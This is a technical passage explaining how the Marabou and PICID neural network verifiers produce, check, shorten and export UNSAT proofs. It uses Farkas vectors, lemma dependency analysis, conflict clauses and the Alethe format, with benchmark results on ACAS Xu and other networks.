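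The balance fails only when more than half of the ReLUs are in the same phase. With the five lemma rules, the solver can finish one split earlier. For 101 inputs, once 50 ReLUs are active, each undecided input can be at most 0, so rule 4 makes the remaining undecided ReLUs inactive and the sum becomes −1. Before then, the rules give no useful bound. Splitting on the ReLUs that carry x_i doesn't help, because they are always active. The tree therefore has at least 2^((n−1)/2) leaves, which is more than 10¹⁵ when n = 101.

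A person can prove the same result in one sentence by noting that a sum of 101 odd numbers is odd, but the proof tree has no rule for parity arguments. A richer format could add one, but probably no format has short proofs for every UNSAT query, because that would imply NP = coNP.

If such a format existed, every UNSAT query would have a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the query, and a checker could verify it in polynomial time. Because neural network verification is NP-complete, a program can translate any Boolean formula, in polynomial time, into a query that is SAT exactly when the formula can be made true. A short UNSAT proof for the query would then also prove that the formula can never be true.

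Recognising formulas that can never be true is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP reduces to it. If all such formulas had short, quickly checkable certificates, every problem in coNP would have them too, so coNP would by definition be contained in NP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" answers gives the opposite inclusion, and the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

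This argument concerns the worst case over all queries, so the queries that matter in practice may still have short proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes to look for them by proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and separately proving that it then also holds for the original. A network with fewer neurons should need fewer splits, but the paper presents the method as work in progress.

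## How much does proof production slow the solver, and how often do proofs fail?

Keeping two vectors for every variable takes time, and rounding errors can corrupt them. Isac and colleagues measured both effects in 2022 by running a proof-producing version of Marabou on ACAS Xu. They tested four properties on each of the 45 networks, 180 queries in total. The results cover only the 113 queries for which Marabou returned UNSAT.

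| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average overhead of proof production | 5.7% |
| Leaves in all the proof trees | over 1.46 million |
| Leaves whose vector failed the check | 77 |
| Proofs without a failed leaf | 97 of 113 |

The other 67 queries were either SAT or unfinished, and the 2022 paper doesn't give separate counts. In later tests for the PICID paper, the verifier NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries and found 135 of them UNSAT. If those tests used the same four properties, the 2022 solver left 22 UNSAT queries unfinished. Those were probably among the hardest, so the averages may not hold for them.

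### How long checking takes

The 2022 paper describes checking as shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which can mean two things. Checking may take 66.5% of the solving time, or it may take 66.5% less, which is about a third of the solving time. For a query that takes 100 seconds to solve without a proof, producing the proof adds about 6 seconds, and checking it brings the total to about 172 seconds under the first reading or 139 under the second.

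The second reading fits better with the paper's introduction, which says checking is "usually considerably faster" than solving, and is closer to later figures. For the unminimised runs in the proof-minimisation paper, Isac and colleagues report an average of 66 seconds to check an ACAS Xu proof and 266 seconds to solve a query. Checking therefore took roughly a quarter as long as solving, but the comparison is inexact because the solving average includes 39 SAT queries, which have no proof to check.

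Checking can also take longer than solving. The same paper includes queries from CORA, a benchmark that tests whether small changes to an image can change a network's classification of it. The network has seven layers of 250 ReLUs. On the 104 UNSAT queries that every tested configuration solved, Marabou took an average of 1,278 seconds to solve a query and 1,633 seconds to check its unminimised proof. These proofs had fewer vectors than the ACAS Xu ones, but each vector took about 33 milliseconds to check, compared with 0.2 for ACAS Xu. This is partly because the checker multiplies every vector by the matrix A, and this network has roughly 40 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network.

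All these times are for Marabou's own floating-point checker. The Imandra checker is far slower. In 2024, Desmartin and colleagues found that it took about 106 seconds per proof on 90 robot-navigation queries, compared with 0.05 seconds for Marabou's.

### What does the 5.7% measure?

Marabou has many components that tighten bounds, but in 2022 only some could justify their results with vectors. Isac and colleagues had added this ability to the ones that apply interval propagation to single rows. For their experiments, they switched off the unsupported components, except for preprocessing.

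They then compared the proof-producing solver with "vanilla Marabou". The paper doesn't specify this baseline's settings, but it says that the experiments ran with unsupported components off, so they were probably off in both runs. If so, the 5.7% overhead is only the time spent updating the vectors and building the tree.

A user who wants proofs also loses any speedup from components that are disabled because they don't support proof production. Suppose a query takes 20 seconds with every component on and 100 seconds with the unsupported ones off. A proof overhead of 5.7% adds only 5.7 seconds to the slower time, but the total of 105.7 seconds is more than five times as long as the query takes with every component on.

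Those numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have published a comparison between proof-producing Marabou and full Marabou on the same queries. Results in the PICID paper suggest how large the loss could be. On the ACAS Xu queries for which every tested tool returned UNSAT, proof-producing Marabou averaged 366 seconds and NeuralSAT averaged 49. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's speed to methods that are much harder to justify in a detailed proof. Some of this sevenfold gap must have other causes, since NeuralSAT is a different program, but the gap is far larger than 5.7%.

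The 5.7% bookkeeping overhead is lower than the operation counts might suggest, since updating one vector can take hundreds of times as many multiplications as computing the bound. The paper doesn't break the figure down, but one likely reason is that many vectors are zero or nearly zero. Another is that the solver spends time on work besides tightening bounds, such as pivoting, updating the assignment and choosing splits.

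The average also leaves out SAT queries. A query isn't known to be SAT until the solver finds a counterexample, so the solver spends extra time building a partial proof that is then not needed.

### Has anyone measured the overhead since?

No later paper on Marabou's proofs appears to repeat the comparison with a run without proof production. In their 2024 paper on Marabou 2.0, Wu and colleagues call the overhead of generating and certifying proofs "only mild", but they refer to the same 113 certificates from 2022.

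Two later papers report overheads, but both measure them against a solver that already produces proofs, so their figures cannot replace the 5.7%. The proof-minimisation paper reports 5% to 24% for one method of shortening proofs and 7% to 20% for another. The PICID paper measures the overhead of writing Marabou's proofs in a standard format. Adding these figures to the 5.7% would mix different benchmarks and versions of the solver.

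The bookkeeping overhead has probably changed since 2022. The solver now avoids adding equations at each split, which cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. If updating the vectors took as long as before while everything else took half the time, an overhead of 5.7% would become 11.4%. The vectors for an ACAS Xu query are also longer, with 605 entries in the later encoding compared with 305 before any split in the 2022 encoding, but the solver no longer has to extend them when it splits. The combined effect would have to be measured.

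Memory may be a bigger problem than time. In the minimisation experiments, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries when it kept every lemma.

### How often do proofs fail?

Of the 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed, or about one in 19,000. But a single failed leaf makes a proof incomplete, because that branch could contain a counterexample, so 16 of the 113 proofs failed, or about 14%.

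Most of those 16 had only a few failed leaves, but one had many. Isac and colleagues suspect that this query is inherently difficult numerically, for instance because some equations have very small coefficients, which magnify rounding errors when simplex divides by them.

One ACAS Xu query continued to cause trouble in the minimisation experiments, where it either failed its proof check or ran out of memory, depending on the configuration. Isac and colleagues again suspect numerical instability. In the PICID experiments, one ACAS Xu proof had an unproved step, which the paper links to the earlier reports. The other ACAS Xu proofs there did well, and all 82 that Marabou itself produced passed an independent checker with exact arithmetic. These 82 proofs probably came from easier queries, since Marabou solved fewer than in 2022, and shorter proofs have fewer leaves that can fail.

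Results on ACAS Xu may not carry over to other networks. CERSYVE is a benchmark of smaller networks, with up to 198 ReLUs, that serve as safety certificates for control systems. Two of Marabou's seven proofs on this benchmark had unproved steps.

### Wrong answers and damaged vectors

A leaf can fail its check either because the solver wrongly declared it UNSAT, or because the leaf is UNSAT but rounding errors made its vector invalid.

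A small change to the running example shows both. Take the leaf with both ReLUs active, in the 2022 encoding, and let y and f2 lie in [0, 0.5] instead of [0.25, 0.5]. Also raise the upper bound of x2 from 1 to 2. The leaf now has a solution, x1 = 2 and x2 = 2, which makes every other variable 0. The vector [−2 1 0 −2 0] gives

−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 ≤ −4 + 4 − 0 = 0

A solver with a rounding error might compute −0.0000001 instead of 0 and declare the leaf UNSAT. An exact checker computes 0, which is not negative, and rejects the vector. No other vector could pass, because the leaf has a solution, and that solution makes every combination of the equations equal to 0.

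If the upper bound of x2 is lowered to 1.999, x1 − x2 is at least 0.001, which forces b2 to −0.002 or less, so this leaf has no solution. The same vector proves it, with a maximum of −0.002. But if rounding changes the fourth entry from −2 to −1.999, as in the earlier example, the terms 0.001·b1 − 0.001·f1 are left over. In this leaf b1 and f1 both have the bounds [0, 10], so these terms can be as large as 0.001·10 − 0 = 0.01. The same error did no harm when the maximum was −2, but here it raises the maximum to 0.008, and the checker rejects the vector even though the solver's answer for the leaf was right.

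In both cases the check ends with a non-negative maximum, so a user can't tell from a failed check alone which of the two has happened. Finding out requires solving the leaf again with more reliable arithmetic.

In 2022, all 77 leaves whose proofs failed had damaged vectors but correct answers. Isac and colleagues conclude in their slides that all of Marabou's answers on the benchmark were correct, even where the proofs were not. For the leaves that passed, this conclusion relies on the floating-point checker.

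On one CERSYVE query, however, PICID wrongly reported UNSAT, although Marabou had found the query to be SAT. PICID's proof had unproved steps, which Isac and colleagues note mark the parts of the search that may have gone wrong. If every other step of such a proof is valid, any counterexample must lie in one of the unproved leaves.

### Recovering a failed leaf

The remedy is to hand the leaf to an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic, usually with exact numbers. In the 2022 experiments, the checker first found the failed leaves in the finished proofs and then passed each one to cvc5, a widely used SMT solver. The PICID paper describes a version in which Marabou tests each vector before storing it:

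1. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the solver builds the vector w from the explanations of the bounds that crossed.
2. It multiplies w by the original matrix and computes the maximum within the ground bounds, as the checker will do later.
3. If the maximum is negative, the solver stores w in the leaf.
4. Otherwise it discards w and marks the leaf as delegated. In a standard-format proof, the leaf appears as a hole, a step whose conclusion has no justification.
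5. An external solver can then take the leaf's subquery, which consists of the original query and the constraints from the case splits above the leaf.

The test in step 2 takes one vector-matrix multiplication, which is little computation compared with the search that led to the leaf. The solver runs the test in floating point, so a vector whose true maximum is extremely close to 0 might pass it but fail a later exact check.

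If the external solver answers UNSAT, the leaf is settled. Isac and colleagues propose using an SMT solver that produces proofs and inserting its proof in place of the bad vector. Without that proof, the user has to trust the answer for the leaf from the SMT solver, which is a far larger program than the checker.

If the external solver returns SAT for the leaf, the verifier was wrong. The leaf only adds constraints to the original query, so the solution also satisfies that query and is a counterexample the user can run through the network. If the solver times out, the leaf stays open and the proof covers every case but that one.

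In 2022, cvc5 found each of the 77 leaves UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so repairing all 16 incomplete proofs took less than 26 minutes of solving time in total.

### Why is a leaf so much easier than the whole query?

In preliminary tests for the PICID paper, cvc5 did not solve any complete ACAS Xu query within two hours.

A complete query is hard mostly because of the search. An average proof from 2022 has about 13,000 leaves, and a solver that starts from the original query has to find the case splits that produce them, or another set that works as well. Even if cvc5 were given all the splits, it would need three days to solve 13,000 leaves at 20 seconds each. Marabou does this work quickly in floating point, and only the few leaves that fail need slower arithmetic.

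At a leaf, the splits have fixed the phases of some ReLUs, and the tighter bounds often fix many others. More importantly, Marabou declares a leaf UNSAT only when it finds a contradiction in the linear constraints. If that contradiction is real, the external solver can ignore the undecided ReLUs and solve a single linear problem, provided it also receives the bounds from the lemmas. Without those bounds, the solver may have to rederive a few or make some splits of its own. For ACAS Xu, this linear problem has several hundred equations. Exact arithmetic slows down every pivot, but one linear problem needs far fewer pivots than a search that solves thousands.

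Isac and colleagues suggest dividing the work this way in general, using a fast verifier for most of it and a precise solver for the small parts that turn out to be numerically difficult.

The 77 quick confirmations are weaker evidence of how long the external solver would take on leaves where the verifier is wrong. If a leaf's linear constraints have a solution, that solution may violate some of the undecided ReLUs, and the solver then has to split on them. With 40 undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of phases. Such a leaf could take much longer than 20 seconds, whether or not it contains a real counterexample.

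## Why do the proofs grow large, and how are they shortened?

A proof needs a refutation for every leaf, so it grows with the number of case splits. But most of the vectors in Marabou's ACAS Xu proofs belong to lemmas, and most of those lemmas are unnecessary. In their proof-minimisation paper, Isac and colleagues counted an average of about 302,000 vectors per ACAS Xu proof and deleted 82% of them. All the deleted vectors belonged to lemmas, because the method never removes a leaf.

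### Why the solver keeps lemmas it never uses

Marabou stores each lemma as soon as it is derived, before it is clear whether any leaf will use the derived bound. It can't store the lemma later, because the next tightening of the causing bound would overwrite the vector that proves that bound's current value.

For linear tightenings, the solver keeps only the latest vector for each bound. But lemmas accumulate, and one ReLU can produce many of them. If the upper bound of b falls from 7 to 5 and later to 4, rule 5 gives first f ≤ 5 and then f ≤ 4, and the solver stores two lemmas. When it leaves a branch, it drops the bounds it derived there, so it may have to derive the same bound again in the next branch and store another lemma.

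Isac and colleagues gave Marabou 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours for each ACAS Xu query. When Marabou kept every lemma, 57 of the 180 queries ran out of memory and none ran out of time. If the solver stored every entry of every vector, 16 gigabytes would hold about 3.3 million vectors, so these 57 searches may have produced ten times as many vectors as the average proof contains. SAT queries have the same problem until the solver finds a counterexample.

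*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* points out that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. SafeNLP, a benchmark that tests whether small changes to a sentence can change its classification, uses networks with only 128 ReLUs. Even so, 272 of its 1,080 queries ran out of memory under a 2-gigabyte limit.

### Tracing the lemmas that a refutation uses

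A refutation uses the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients in the combined row w·A and the lower bounds of variables with negative ones. In the three-input network from the PICID paper by Isac and colleagues, the solver learns the lemma a2 ≤ 0 at the root. In the leaf where the first ReLU is active, a2 has the coefficient −1, so the refutation uses the query's lower bound, a2 ≥ 0. In the other leaf, the row −f2 + f1 + o is at most −2 and does not contain a2. Neither leaf uses the lemma, so the solver can delete it.

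A lemma that a leaf does use may depend on earlier lemmas, which the proof must then keep as well. Dependency analysis finds them all by working backwards from each leaf:

1. When the solver refutes a leaf with a vector w, it computes the coefficients of w·A.
2. For each nonzero coefficient, it looks up where the corresponding bound came from. It keeps a record of this for every bound.
3. If the bound came from a lemma, the solver marks that lemma as needed and repeats the first two steps with the lemma's own vector.
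4. The analysis ends when all the remaining bounds come from the query or from case splits.

(PICID also collects the case splits that the analysis reaches, and uses them to guide the search.)

Numbering the lemmas chronologically keeps this lookup from becoming circular. Suppose lemma 12 derived f ≤ 5, lemma 40 used that bound, and lemma 90 used lemma 40 to derive f ≤ 3. The current bound on f comes from lemma 90, but when the analysis reaches lemma 40, it considers only lower-numbered lemmas, so it finds lemma 12.

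Many vectors can depend on the same lemma, so the solver also records which lemmas it has analysed and analyses each one at most once. Each analysis requires one vector-matrix multiplication, about as much work as checking the vector.

The solver can delete lemmas while the search is running. Once it has refuted everything below a lemma's node, no later leaf can use that lemma. If the analysis hasn't marked the lemma by then, the solver deletes it. It can delete lemmas from deep in the tree almost immediately, but must keep those at the root until the search ends.

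### Dropping lemmas that a refutation can do without

Dependency analysis keeps every lemma that a refutation uses, even if the refutation would work without it. A leaf's vector only has to make the maximum of the combined row, which Isac and colleagues call Δ, negative. If Δ is −2, the vector would still refute the leaf with looser bounds, as long as they raised the maximum by less than 2.

Their second step, dependency minimisation, uses this slack to drop lemmas. If a lemma tightened the bound of x_j, its contribution is the absolute value of the coefficient c_j times the distance between the lemma's bound and the query's original bound. Dropping the lemma raises the maximum by at most that amount.

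The paper illustrates both steps on a network with two inputs and three ReLUs:

- b1 = x1 − x2
- b2 = −2·f1
- b3 = f1
- y = f2 + 2·f3

Both inputs lie in [1, 2], and the query asks whether y can be at most −1. It can't, because y is a sum of non-negative terms. For simplicity, every bound that the query doesn't state is −1 or 1. The solver learns two lemmas at the root:

- f2 ≤ 0, because b2 = −2·f1 is at most 0
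- b3 ≤ 0, because f3 = ½·y − ½·f2 is at most −0.5

It then refutes the root with a vector that gives

−f1 + b3 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y = 0

The left-hand side is at most 0 + 0 − 0 − 0 − 2 = −2, so Δ is −2. (In practice, f3 ≤ −0.5 already contradicts f3 ≥ 0, so a solver could have stopped there.)

This refutation uses the lower bounds of f1, f2 and f3 and the upper bounds of b3 and y. Of these bounds, only b3 ≤ 0 comes from a lemma, whose vector uses f2 ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1, both from the query. Nothing uses the lemma f2 ≤ 0, so dependency analysis removes it.

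Minimisation then removes the other lemma. Without it, the upper bound of b3 is 1 again, so its contribution is 1·(1 − 0) = 1. The maximum rises from −2 to −1, which is still negative. The proof now consists of a single vector and no lemmas.

When a vector depends on several lemmas, the algorithm sorts them by contribution and drops the smallest first, stopping before the total dropped contribution exceeds the slack. This removes as many lemmas as possible from that vector, because if the k smallest contributions together exceed the slack, so do any other k.

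At a leaf, the contributions of the dropped lemmas must total strictly less than |Δ|. The paper's pseudocode also allows equality, which would be a mistake there. If the original upper bound of b3 were 2, the lemma's contribution would be 2, and dropping the lemma would raise the maximum to exactly 0, which is not a contradiction.

A lemma's vector only has to prove the causing bound, so its slack is the difference between the bound it proves and the causing bound. It can safely use all of this slack. For example, if the vector proves b2 ≤ −2 and the lemma needs only b2 ≤ 0, the slack is 2, and using all of it still leaves b2 ≤ 0.

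Dropping lemmas also makes a proof more sensitive to rounding, because it can leave the maximum barely below 0. This seems to have caused little trouble on ACAS Xu, where only the one suspect query failed its proof check. However, a checker that uses exact arithmetic might reject more proofs than Marabou's own checker does.

The calculation can also overestimate what a lemma contributes, because it always measures from the query's original bound, even if a case split has since tightened that bound. In the running example, the original bound is b2 ≥ −20, a split can add b2 ≥ 0, and a lemma can derive b2 ≥ 0.25. Within that branch, losing the lemma would loosen the bound by only 0.25, but the algorithm counts 20.25. Since the error is always an overestimate, its only harm is that the solver keeps some lemmas it could have dropped.

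### Which lemmas should go first?

Dropping as many lemmas as possible from each vector does not always give the shortest proof. Suppose a vector has a slack of 1 and depends on lemmas P and Q, which contribute 0.5 and 0.6. The algorithm can drop either one but not both. It would drop P, but if another vector needs P, the proof has to keep both lemmas. Dropping Q instead would let the proof keep only P. Isac and colleagues therefore added a rule that the algorithm tries to drop only lemmas not already marked as needed.

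They also tested a global variant that first counts how many lemmas each lemma depends on, directly or indirectly. It tries to drop the lemmas with the highest counts first and uses the contribution only to break ties. If a lemma contributes too much, it keeps that lemma and tries the next, until it can't drop any more.

For example, suppose the slack is 1, one lemma contributes 0.9 and depends on ten others, and three more lemmas contribute 0.3 each and depend on none. The first algorithm would drop the three small ones. The global variant would drop the large one, which could remove eleven lemmas from the proof if nothing else uses those ten.

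Neither algorithm guarantees the smallest proof, because both process each leaf as soon as the solver refutes it, when the lemmas that later leaves will need are still unknown. In the last example, if a later leaf used all ten of the other lemmas, the global variant would have removed only one lemma, while the first algorithm could have removed three.

Both algorithms also keep each vector as it is, although a different vector might need fewer lemmas. In the paper's example, the vector [0 0 0 −1 0 0 0] gives −f2 − 2·f3 + y, which is at most −1 and uses no lemmas. A solver could search for better vectors using existing methods that find a minimal set of contradictory constraints, but these methods usually solve many linear problems. Isac and colleagues leave this search for future work.

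Case splits also stay in the proof, so neither algorithm could turn the published two-split tree for the running example into the one-lemma proof.

### How much shorter do the proofs get?

Isac and colleagues tested the algorithms on six benchmarks. The table gives averages for the first minimisation algorithm, which drops the smallest contributions first. MaxLeaky is the benchmark with the wine-classification network.

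| Benchmark | Vectors with all lemmas | After dependency analysis | After minimisation | Change in checking time | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | −88% | +11% |
| CERSYVE | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 | −81% | +7% |
| CORA | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | −84% | +24% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 | −29% | −2% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | −66% | +5% |
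| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | −84% | +2% |

Minimisation reduced the number of vectors by 37% to 82%, and dependency analysis alone accounts for most of the reduction. The paper's conclusion calls the effect of dependency analysis "an order of magnitude", but the largest reduction in its results is a factor of about five.

These averages cover only the queries that every tested configuration solved. They therefore leave out the searches that ran out of memory when all lemmas were kept, where the savings matter most.

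The global variant's proofs were almost the same size as the first algorithm's on five of the six benchmarks and longer on CORA, where they averaged 11,550 vectors. The global variant increased solving time by 10% on CORA, compared with 24% for the first algorithm, but by 20% on CERSYVE, compared with 7%. Counting dependencies across the whole proof therefore seems to bring little benefit.

The time saved in checking usually outweighs the extra solving time. On CORA, minimisation added about 305 seconds to the average solving time but cut the average checking time by about 1,367 seconds. On ACAS Xu, it added 29 seconds and saved 59. (The solving times again include SAT queries.)

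Some of these changes come from new data structures rather than from shorter proofs. Isac and colleagues also ran Marabou with the new data structures but without the analysis. On ACAS Xu, this cut the checking time by 30% without removing any vectors. On the other five benchmarks, it cut the solving time by 2% to 7%, which hides part of the time the analysis adds. On MaxLeaky, for example, minimisation appears to save 2% of the solving time, but it adds 6% compared with the run that used the same data structures.

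Shorter proofs could help the much slower Imandra checker of Desmartin and colleagues even more. Isac and colleagues plan to measure the savings once that checker supports lemmas.

### Memory and solved queries

On ACAS Xu, deleting lemmas during the search allowed Marabou to finish many queries that had previously run out of memory.

| Method | UNSAT | SAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
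| All lemmas kept | 82 | 41 | 0 | 57 |
| Dependency analysis | 107 | 44 | 29 | 0 |
| Smallest contributions first | 104 | 44 | 21 | 11 |
| Global variant | 96 | 44 | 20 | 20 |

Dependency analysis alone gave the best result: the number of UNSAT queries solved rose from 82 to 107, and no query ran out of memory. Both minimisation algorithms produced shorter proofs on the queries that every configuration solved, but they solved fewer queries overall, and some still ran out of memory. Isac and colleagues don't explain why. For hard queries on networks like these, the simpler method may be the better choice.

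On CORA, the main problem was time rather than memory. When Marabou kept all lemmas, it found 107 of the 189 queries UNSAT and timed out on 81. Minimisation raised the UNSAT count to 122, mainly because checking took less time.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On SafeNLP, minimisation raised the number of UNSAT results from 196 to 219, but 208 queries still exceeded the 2-gigabyte memory limit and 54 timed out. On MaxLeaky, where the proofs shrank least, the number of UNSAT results fell from 163 to 162, probably because the solver has to store extra information about each lemma. One CERSYVE query ran out of memory with every method.

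## Can proofs guide the search and be written in a standard format?

Dependency analysis finds which lemmas and case splits a refutation uses. If a branch contains 20 splits and its refutation uses only two of them, the same contradiction will occur in every other branch that makes those two choices, so a solver that records the pair can skip those branches. PICID, the verifier that Isac and colleagues built on Marabou, skips branches this way. It also writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an existing, independently developed checker can read.

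The PICID paper starts on page 639 of *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026), among the papers on neural network verification. The conference took place in Graz in September 2026.

### How clause learning works

A SAT solver looks for a true or false value for each Boolean variable so that every clause in a list is true. A clause joins statements with "or", such as "p or not q".

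The solver starts with a decision, such as making p true, and works out what follows from it. If only one statement in a clause can still be true, the solver has to make it true, which is called unit propagation. If every statement in some clause is false, the solver has reached a conflict and must undo at least one decision.

The simplest response to a conflict is to reverse the last decision. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) works out which decisions caused the conflict and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Suppose the solver made p, q, r and s true, in that order, and the conflict follows from p and s alone. The solver learns the clause "not p or not s", goes back to the point where only p was set, and immediately makes s false. Without the clause, it might run into the same conflict for each of the other three combinations of q and r.

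PICID gives each ReLU a Boolean variable (v1, v2 and so on) that is true when the ReLU is active. The SAT solver CaDiCaL splits cases by deciding the values of these variables, without access to the network's weights or bounds. Marabou turns the chosen phases into bounds and searches for a contradiction with simplex and bound tightening. If it finds a contradiction, it returns a clause. This arrangement is called CDCL(T), where T stands for the theory that the second solver handles, here linear arithmetic. The two programs communicate through IPASIR-UP, an interface that lets an outside program take part in a SAT solver's search.

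### From a refutation to a clause

Marabou could always return a clause that negates every decision in the branch. That clause would be correct but nearly useless, because it rules out only the branch that Marabou has just refuted. Isac and colleagues write that some earlier verifiers learn such naive clauses, while others call a solver again to find shorter ones. PICID gets a shorter clause from the refutation it already has:

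1. Compute w·A and list the bounds that its maximum uses.
2. If a bound comes from a decision, add the opposite phase to the clause.
3. If a bound comes from a lemma, repeat these steps with the lemma's vector.
4. If a bound comes from the query, add nothing.

This is the dependency analysis from the previous section with one extra action for decisions. PICID also uses the minimisation step that Isac and colleagues developed to shorten proofs, because dropping a lemma can also shorten the clause by removing the decisions that lemma depends on.

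The refutation uses only the bounds from the query and the listed decisions, so it works in any branch that contains those decisions. No solution of the query can therefore have all the phases that those decisions fix, so the clause holds for the whole query, whereas a lemma may hold only below the node where the solver learned it.

The same vector can produce different clauses, depending on where its bounds came from. In the later encoding of the running example, the vector [0 1 0 0 −1] gives −2·f1 − f2 + a2, which is at most −0.25 when a2 ≤ 0. If CaDiCaL decided that the second ReLU is active, the bound a2 ≤ 0 comes from that decision, and the clause is "v2 is inactive".

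Suppose instead that CaDiCaL decided the first ReLU is inactive. Then f1 ≤ 0, so b2 = −2·f1 is at least 0, and Marabou learns a2 ≤ 0 as a lemma. The analysis now has to examine the lemma's vector, [0 1 0 0 0], which uses f1 ≤ 0. That bound comes from the decision on the first ReLU, so the clause is "v1 is active".

Clauses can also make a case split unnecessary, which the minimisation algorithms could not do. In the published tree for the running example, the solver splits on the first ReLU and then, in the active branch, on the second. The two leaves below the second split give these clauses:

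- When the second ReLU is inactive, f2 ≤ 0 contradicts f2 ≥ 0.25. The clause is "v2 is active".
- When both ReLUs are active, the vector [−2 1 0 2 0] uses b2 ≥ 0, which comes from the second split, and a1 ≥ 0, which always holds. The clause is "v2 is inactive".

Neither clause contains v1, and they contradict each other, so the whole query is UNSAT. A solver that started with the active phase of the first ReLU would not need to try its inactive phase.

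### The three-input example

The PICID paper illustrates the method on the three-input network introduced earlier. Its inputs lie in [0, 1], and the query asks whether o can be at most −2. The equations are:

1. i1 − i2 − b1 = 0
2. 2·i2 + i3 − b2 = 0
3. f2 − f1 − o = 0
4. f1 − b1 − a1 = 0
5. f2 − b2 − a2 = 0

In the branch where v1 is active, the vector w = [1 −1 −1 −1 1] gives the same row as before:

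i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0

The table traces each bound that the maximum uses.

| Variable | Coefficient | Bound used | Source of the bound | Largest value of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 1 | i1 ≤ 1 | query | 1 |
| i2 | −3 | i2 ≥ 0 | query | 0 |
| i3 | −1 | i3 ≥ 0 | query | 0 |
| a1 | 1 | a1 ≤ 0 | decision that v1 is active | 0 |
| a2 | −1 | a2 ≥ 0 | query | 0 |
| o | 1 | o ≤ −2 | query | −2 |

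The terms add up to −1, so the branch has no solution. Only a1 ≤ 0 comes from a decision, which gives the clause "v1 is inactive".

CaDiCaL now makes v1 inactive by unit propagation, without a decision. Marabou adds f1 ≤ 0, and the vector [0 0 −1 0 0] gives −f2 + f1 + o, which is at most −2. The resulting clause, "v1 is active", contradicts the earlier clause, so the query is UNSAT.

With only two ReLUs, the clause "v1 is inactive" saves no work. It would save work if the network had ten more ReLUs and CaDiCaL had decided their phases before reaching v1. The clause would then rule out v1 being active for all 1,024 combinations of those ten phases, whereas a clause that negated all eleven decisions would rule it out for only one.

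### Reusing clauses in later queries

Learned clauses can also be reused after a query ends. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) combines Marabou and CaDiCaL to carry clauses from one query to another about the same network. The later query's input and output regions must lie within those of the earlier query. Any solution of the later query then also solves the earlier one, so a combination of phases that was impossible before is still impossible.

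One of their tests measured the largest change to a handwritten digit image that could not alter the network's answer. This takes a series of queries with different limits on the change, and a query with a smaller limit can reuse clauses from one with a larger limit. Clause reuse cut the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds, and the solver finished 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160. Another test involved safety certificates for a spacecraft docking controller, where the verifier halves the input region whenever a query times out. There, clause reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. In a third test, which identified the pixels that determine how a network classifies a traffic sign, clause reuse hardly changed the final results.

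Elsaleh and colleagues define a conflict clause from the decisions in the refuted branch. PICID's clauses are shorter, so they might increase the savings. They would also be easy to justify in a proof for the later query. Narrowing the input or output region cannot raise the maximum of w·A·V, so the vector that originally proved a clause still proves it.

### What is Alethe?

Marabou's own proofs need a checker written for Marabou. Alethe is a text format for proofs from SMT solvers that uses the same notation as SMT-LIB, the standard language for writing SMT problems. The solvers veriT and cvc5 can produce Alethe proofs, and the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Coq can reconstruct them.

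An Alethe proof begins with assumptions, which for PICID are the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints of the query. Each later step contains a clause, the rule that justifies it and references to the earlier steps it uses. The last step derives the empty clause, which has no statements and so can never be true. This proves that the assumptions contradict one another.

PICID's proofs rely mainly on two rules. Resolution takes one clause that contains a statement and another that contains its negation, and joins their remaining parts. From "p or q" and "not p or r", it gives "q or r". The other rule, la_generic, handles linear arithmetic and takes a list of constraints that are claimed to conflict, with a multiplier for each. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results and checks that the sum is a contradiction between constants.

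Isac and colleagues used the checker Carcara, developed by SMITE, a research group at the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais in Brazil. Carcara reads the proof and the original problem file, then reports the proof as "valid" if every step passes, "invalid" if a step contains an error, or "holey" if it finds no error but some steps lack a justification it can check.

### Turning a Farkas vector into an Alethe step

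A Farkas vector has multipliers only for the equations, while la_generic also requires one for each bound. The translation keeps the multipliers in w and assigns the multiplier |c_j| to each bound used in the maximum, where c_j is the coefficient of that bound's variable in w·A.

Adding these bounds to the combined equation, each written as a quantity that cannot be negative, gives

Σ c_j·x_j + Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·(u(x_j) − x_j) + Σ (c_j < 0) (−c_j)·(x_j − l(x_j))

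For a positive c_j, the terms c_j·x_j and −c_j·x_j cancel, leaving c_j·u(x_j). For a negative c_j, the same cancellation leaves c_j·l(x_j). The whole expression therefore equals

Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·u(x_j) + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·l(x_j)

This is the maximum from Farkas's lemma, which is a negative constant because w is a refutation.

For w = [1 −1 −1 −1 1], the five equations keep the multipliers 1, −1, −1, −1 and 1. The lower bound of i2 gets 3, and the other five bounds in the table get 1 each. The sum is

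(i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o) + (1 − i1) + 3·i2 + i3 + (0 − a1) + a2 + (−2 − o) = −1

Every variable cancels, as the rule requires.

A slightly rounded w can still give a valid step, but any variable that no longer cancels in w·A then needs a bound with its own multiplier. The solver also has to compute w·A exactly, because if it rounded a coefficient, that variable would not cancel and an exact checker would reject the step.

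These steps can be long. A single refutation for an ACAS Xu query with 605 equations and 910 variables could need up to 1,515 multipliers, though it would normally use far fewer.

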